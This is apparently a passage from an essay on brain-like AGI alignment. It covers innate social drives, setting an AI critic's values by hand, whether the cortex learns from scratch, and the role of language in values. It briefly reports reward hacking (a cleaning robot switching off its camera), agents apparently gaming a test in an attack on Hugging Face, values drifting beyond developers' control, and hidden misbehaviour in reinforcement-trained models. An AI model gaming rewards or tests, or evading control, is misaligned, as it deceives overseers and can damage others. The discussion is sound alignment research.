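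Other studies link particular cells in the hypothalamus to social drives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals meet again. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set of neurons involved in mating. These findings are good evidence for innate social drives in the Steering Subsystem, but they don't show how such drives attach to a concept as abstract as "respected colleague".

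Songbirds are a closer example. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to the memorised song or further from it, even though no food follows. The bird's brain is therefore producing a teaching signal by comparing its singing with a song it has learned. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a potential mate. Marblestone attributes the comparison to something like a Thought Assessor, which seems plausible, though other mechanisms could also compare two sounds.

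Byrnes also points to fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to separate compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning. This is encouraging for his theory, which needs many teaching signals, but a brain can have many teaching signals for other reasons. In the mice that Greenstreet and colleagues studied, dopamine in the tail of the striatum seemed to signal unexpected actions rather than an innate reaction.

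Marblestone expects a proper test to need very large brain-mapping projects. He suggests comparing related species with different social instincts. Voles could work well, since some species form lasting pairs and others don't. If the species differed mainly in the hypothalamus, that would support Byrnes's view.

### Setting the critic's values directly

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of dopamine and the basal ganglia, would intervene at a different point. He suggests that human values are largely the value estimates of a critic, which can evaluate ideas as abstract as freedom. If an AI had a critic like this, developers could wait until the AI understood the world, prompt it to think about human flourishing, and then raise the value its critic assigns to the active concepts. This would avoid much of the symbol grounding problem, because the AI would have learned the concepts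 before developers needed to identify them.

The plan works only if the critic controls what the AI does. The CoinRun agent didn't use its critic's values to choose actions, so changing them after training would have had little effect. Herd envisions an agent that imagines the results of its plans and uses the critic to compare them. One commenter objected that even people don't work this way, since most don't want heroin even though it would strongly excite their reward system. Herd replied that people who consider heroin also imagine addiction, which the critic rates very badly.

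A value set by hand might also not last. Suppose developers set the value of human flourishing at 10, but the AI's rewards have nothing to do with flourishing. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary correction would reduce the value to about 1.2 after 20 updates. Herd's method would therefore still need a suitable reward function, or a way to stop the correction. He acknowledges that the AI's values could shift once it was out of its developers' control.

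### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

*New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* gives Byrnes's rough list of who agrees and disagrees with him. Supporters include Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, and Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain into a part that learns and an older part. Opponents include evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Others compare evolution to pretraining, which would mean that a newborn's cortex already has some useful abilities.

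If the cortex had an innate concept of a person, genes could attach reactions to it directly, and the brain would need Thought Assessors less. Byrnes concedes that critics could cite the difficulty of explaining social instincts as a reason to reject learning from scratch. He replies partly that he can't think of another way to build most of these instincts within his model, but this won't persuade anyone who rejects the model. He is more specific about newborns, whose interest in faces he attributes to a brainstem mechanism.

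The dispute matters less to AI designers than to neuroscientists, because an AI that starts with random weights will have to learn its concepts, and its programmers will have to connect its rewards to them, whether or not babies also start without concepts. But if Byrnes is wrong about the cortex, evolution's solution to this problem may depend on innate concepts that the AI lacks, and copying the hypothalamus would not be enough.

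### Would it really want anything?

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that copying the brain's cost functions would reproduce only half of motivation. In his view, living things act because of the constant random activity of their own physical parts, which their structure channels but doesn't fully determine. He compares this to a fire, where a person can arrange the wood but the fire spreads by itself once lit. Digital computers suppress random physical activity so that programs run exactly as written, so he concludes that a simulated agent has no motivation of its own and cannot truly value anything.

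He expects this lack to cause reward hacking, as when a cleaning robot switches off its camera because it gets a reward for seeing no mess. But Olds and Milner's rats were alive and still worked to stimulate their own brains, so reward hacking doesn't distinguish living agents from simulated ones.

Byrnes answers the related claim that intelligence needs a body by saying that programmers could supply a virtual body and virtual hormones if these turned out to matter. That wouldn't satisfy Kiefer, who objects to the digital hardware. Kiefer also doubts that such systems will spontaneously become successful schemers, but the attack on Hugging Face makes this doubt less reassuring, because the company would have suffered the same damage whether or not the agents truly valued passing their test.

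### Values from language and culture

The AI researcher Beren Millidge shares Byrnes's interest in the brain but places more weight on language. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he uses neuroscience and machine learning to ask how human values form, hoping the answer will help people design better alignment methods. He thinks innate rewards leave human values largely unspecified. In his view, people learn abstract concepts such as justice, often from other people's words, and then attach value to them. As a result, much of what they care about comes from their culture.

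Byrnes doubts that words are so important, because many words have two meanings and people easily value one without the other. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he mostly meant abstract concepts in the cortex, which brings their views closer. Byrnes also counts impressing one's friends as an innate reward, like eating when hungry. He says he came to value integrity through social rewards and now feels some pull towards it even when he knows he won't get caught.

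Both could be right. The reward for approval could be innate while the culture determines what earns it, such as generosity in one child's community and thrift in another's. So a designer could write a good reward function and still produce an AI with bad values if it learned from the wrong people. Byrnes accepts that the training environment matters too.

The larger disagreement is about which AI systems people will build. Millidge expects future systems to be built around a language model, which would already have human concepts that rewards could act on. Byrnes told Millidge he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus if he expected the same.

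### Where language models fit

Byrnes grants that today's language models don't work like this, and he treats them as outside his subject. He thinks that learning by imitation makes them fairly sensible about following instructions, but also limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. He says they can't, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects developers to eventually turn to more brain-like methods for such work. Marblestone is more cautious, and writes in Asterisk that if large language models turn out to be sufficient, Byrnes's model of the brain has little bearing on AI safety.

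Byrnes says that his argument about hidden misbehaviour also holds for language models if their abilities come to depend mostly on reinforcement learning rather than imitation. Developers could respond by designing better training rewards, including some that depend on a model's internal activity, but those rewards would no longer operate once the model was released with fixed weights. A person's Steering Subsystem, by contrast, keeps responding to new thoughts for life, so Byrnes would feel bad about the aliens each time someone offered him another button.
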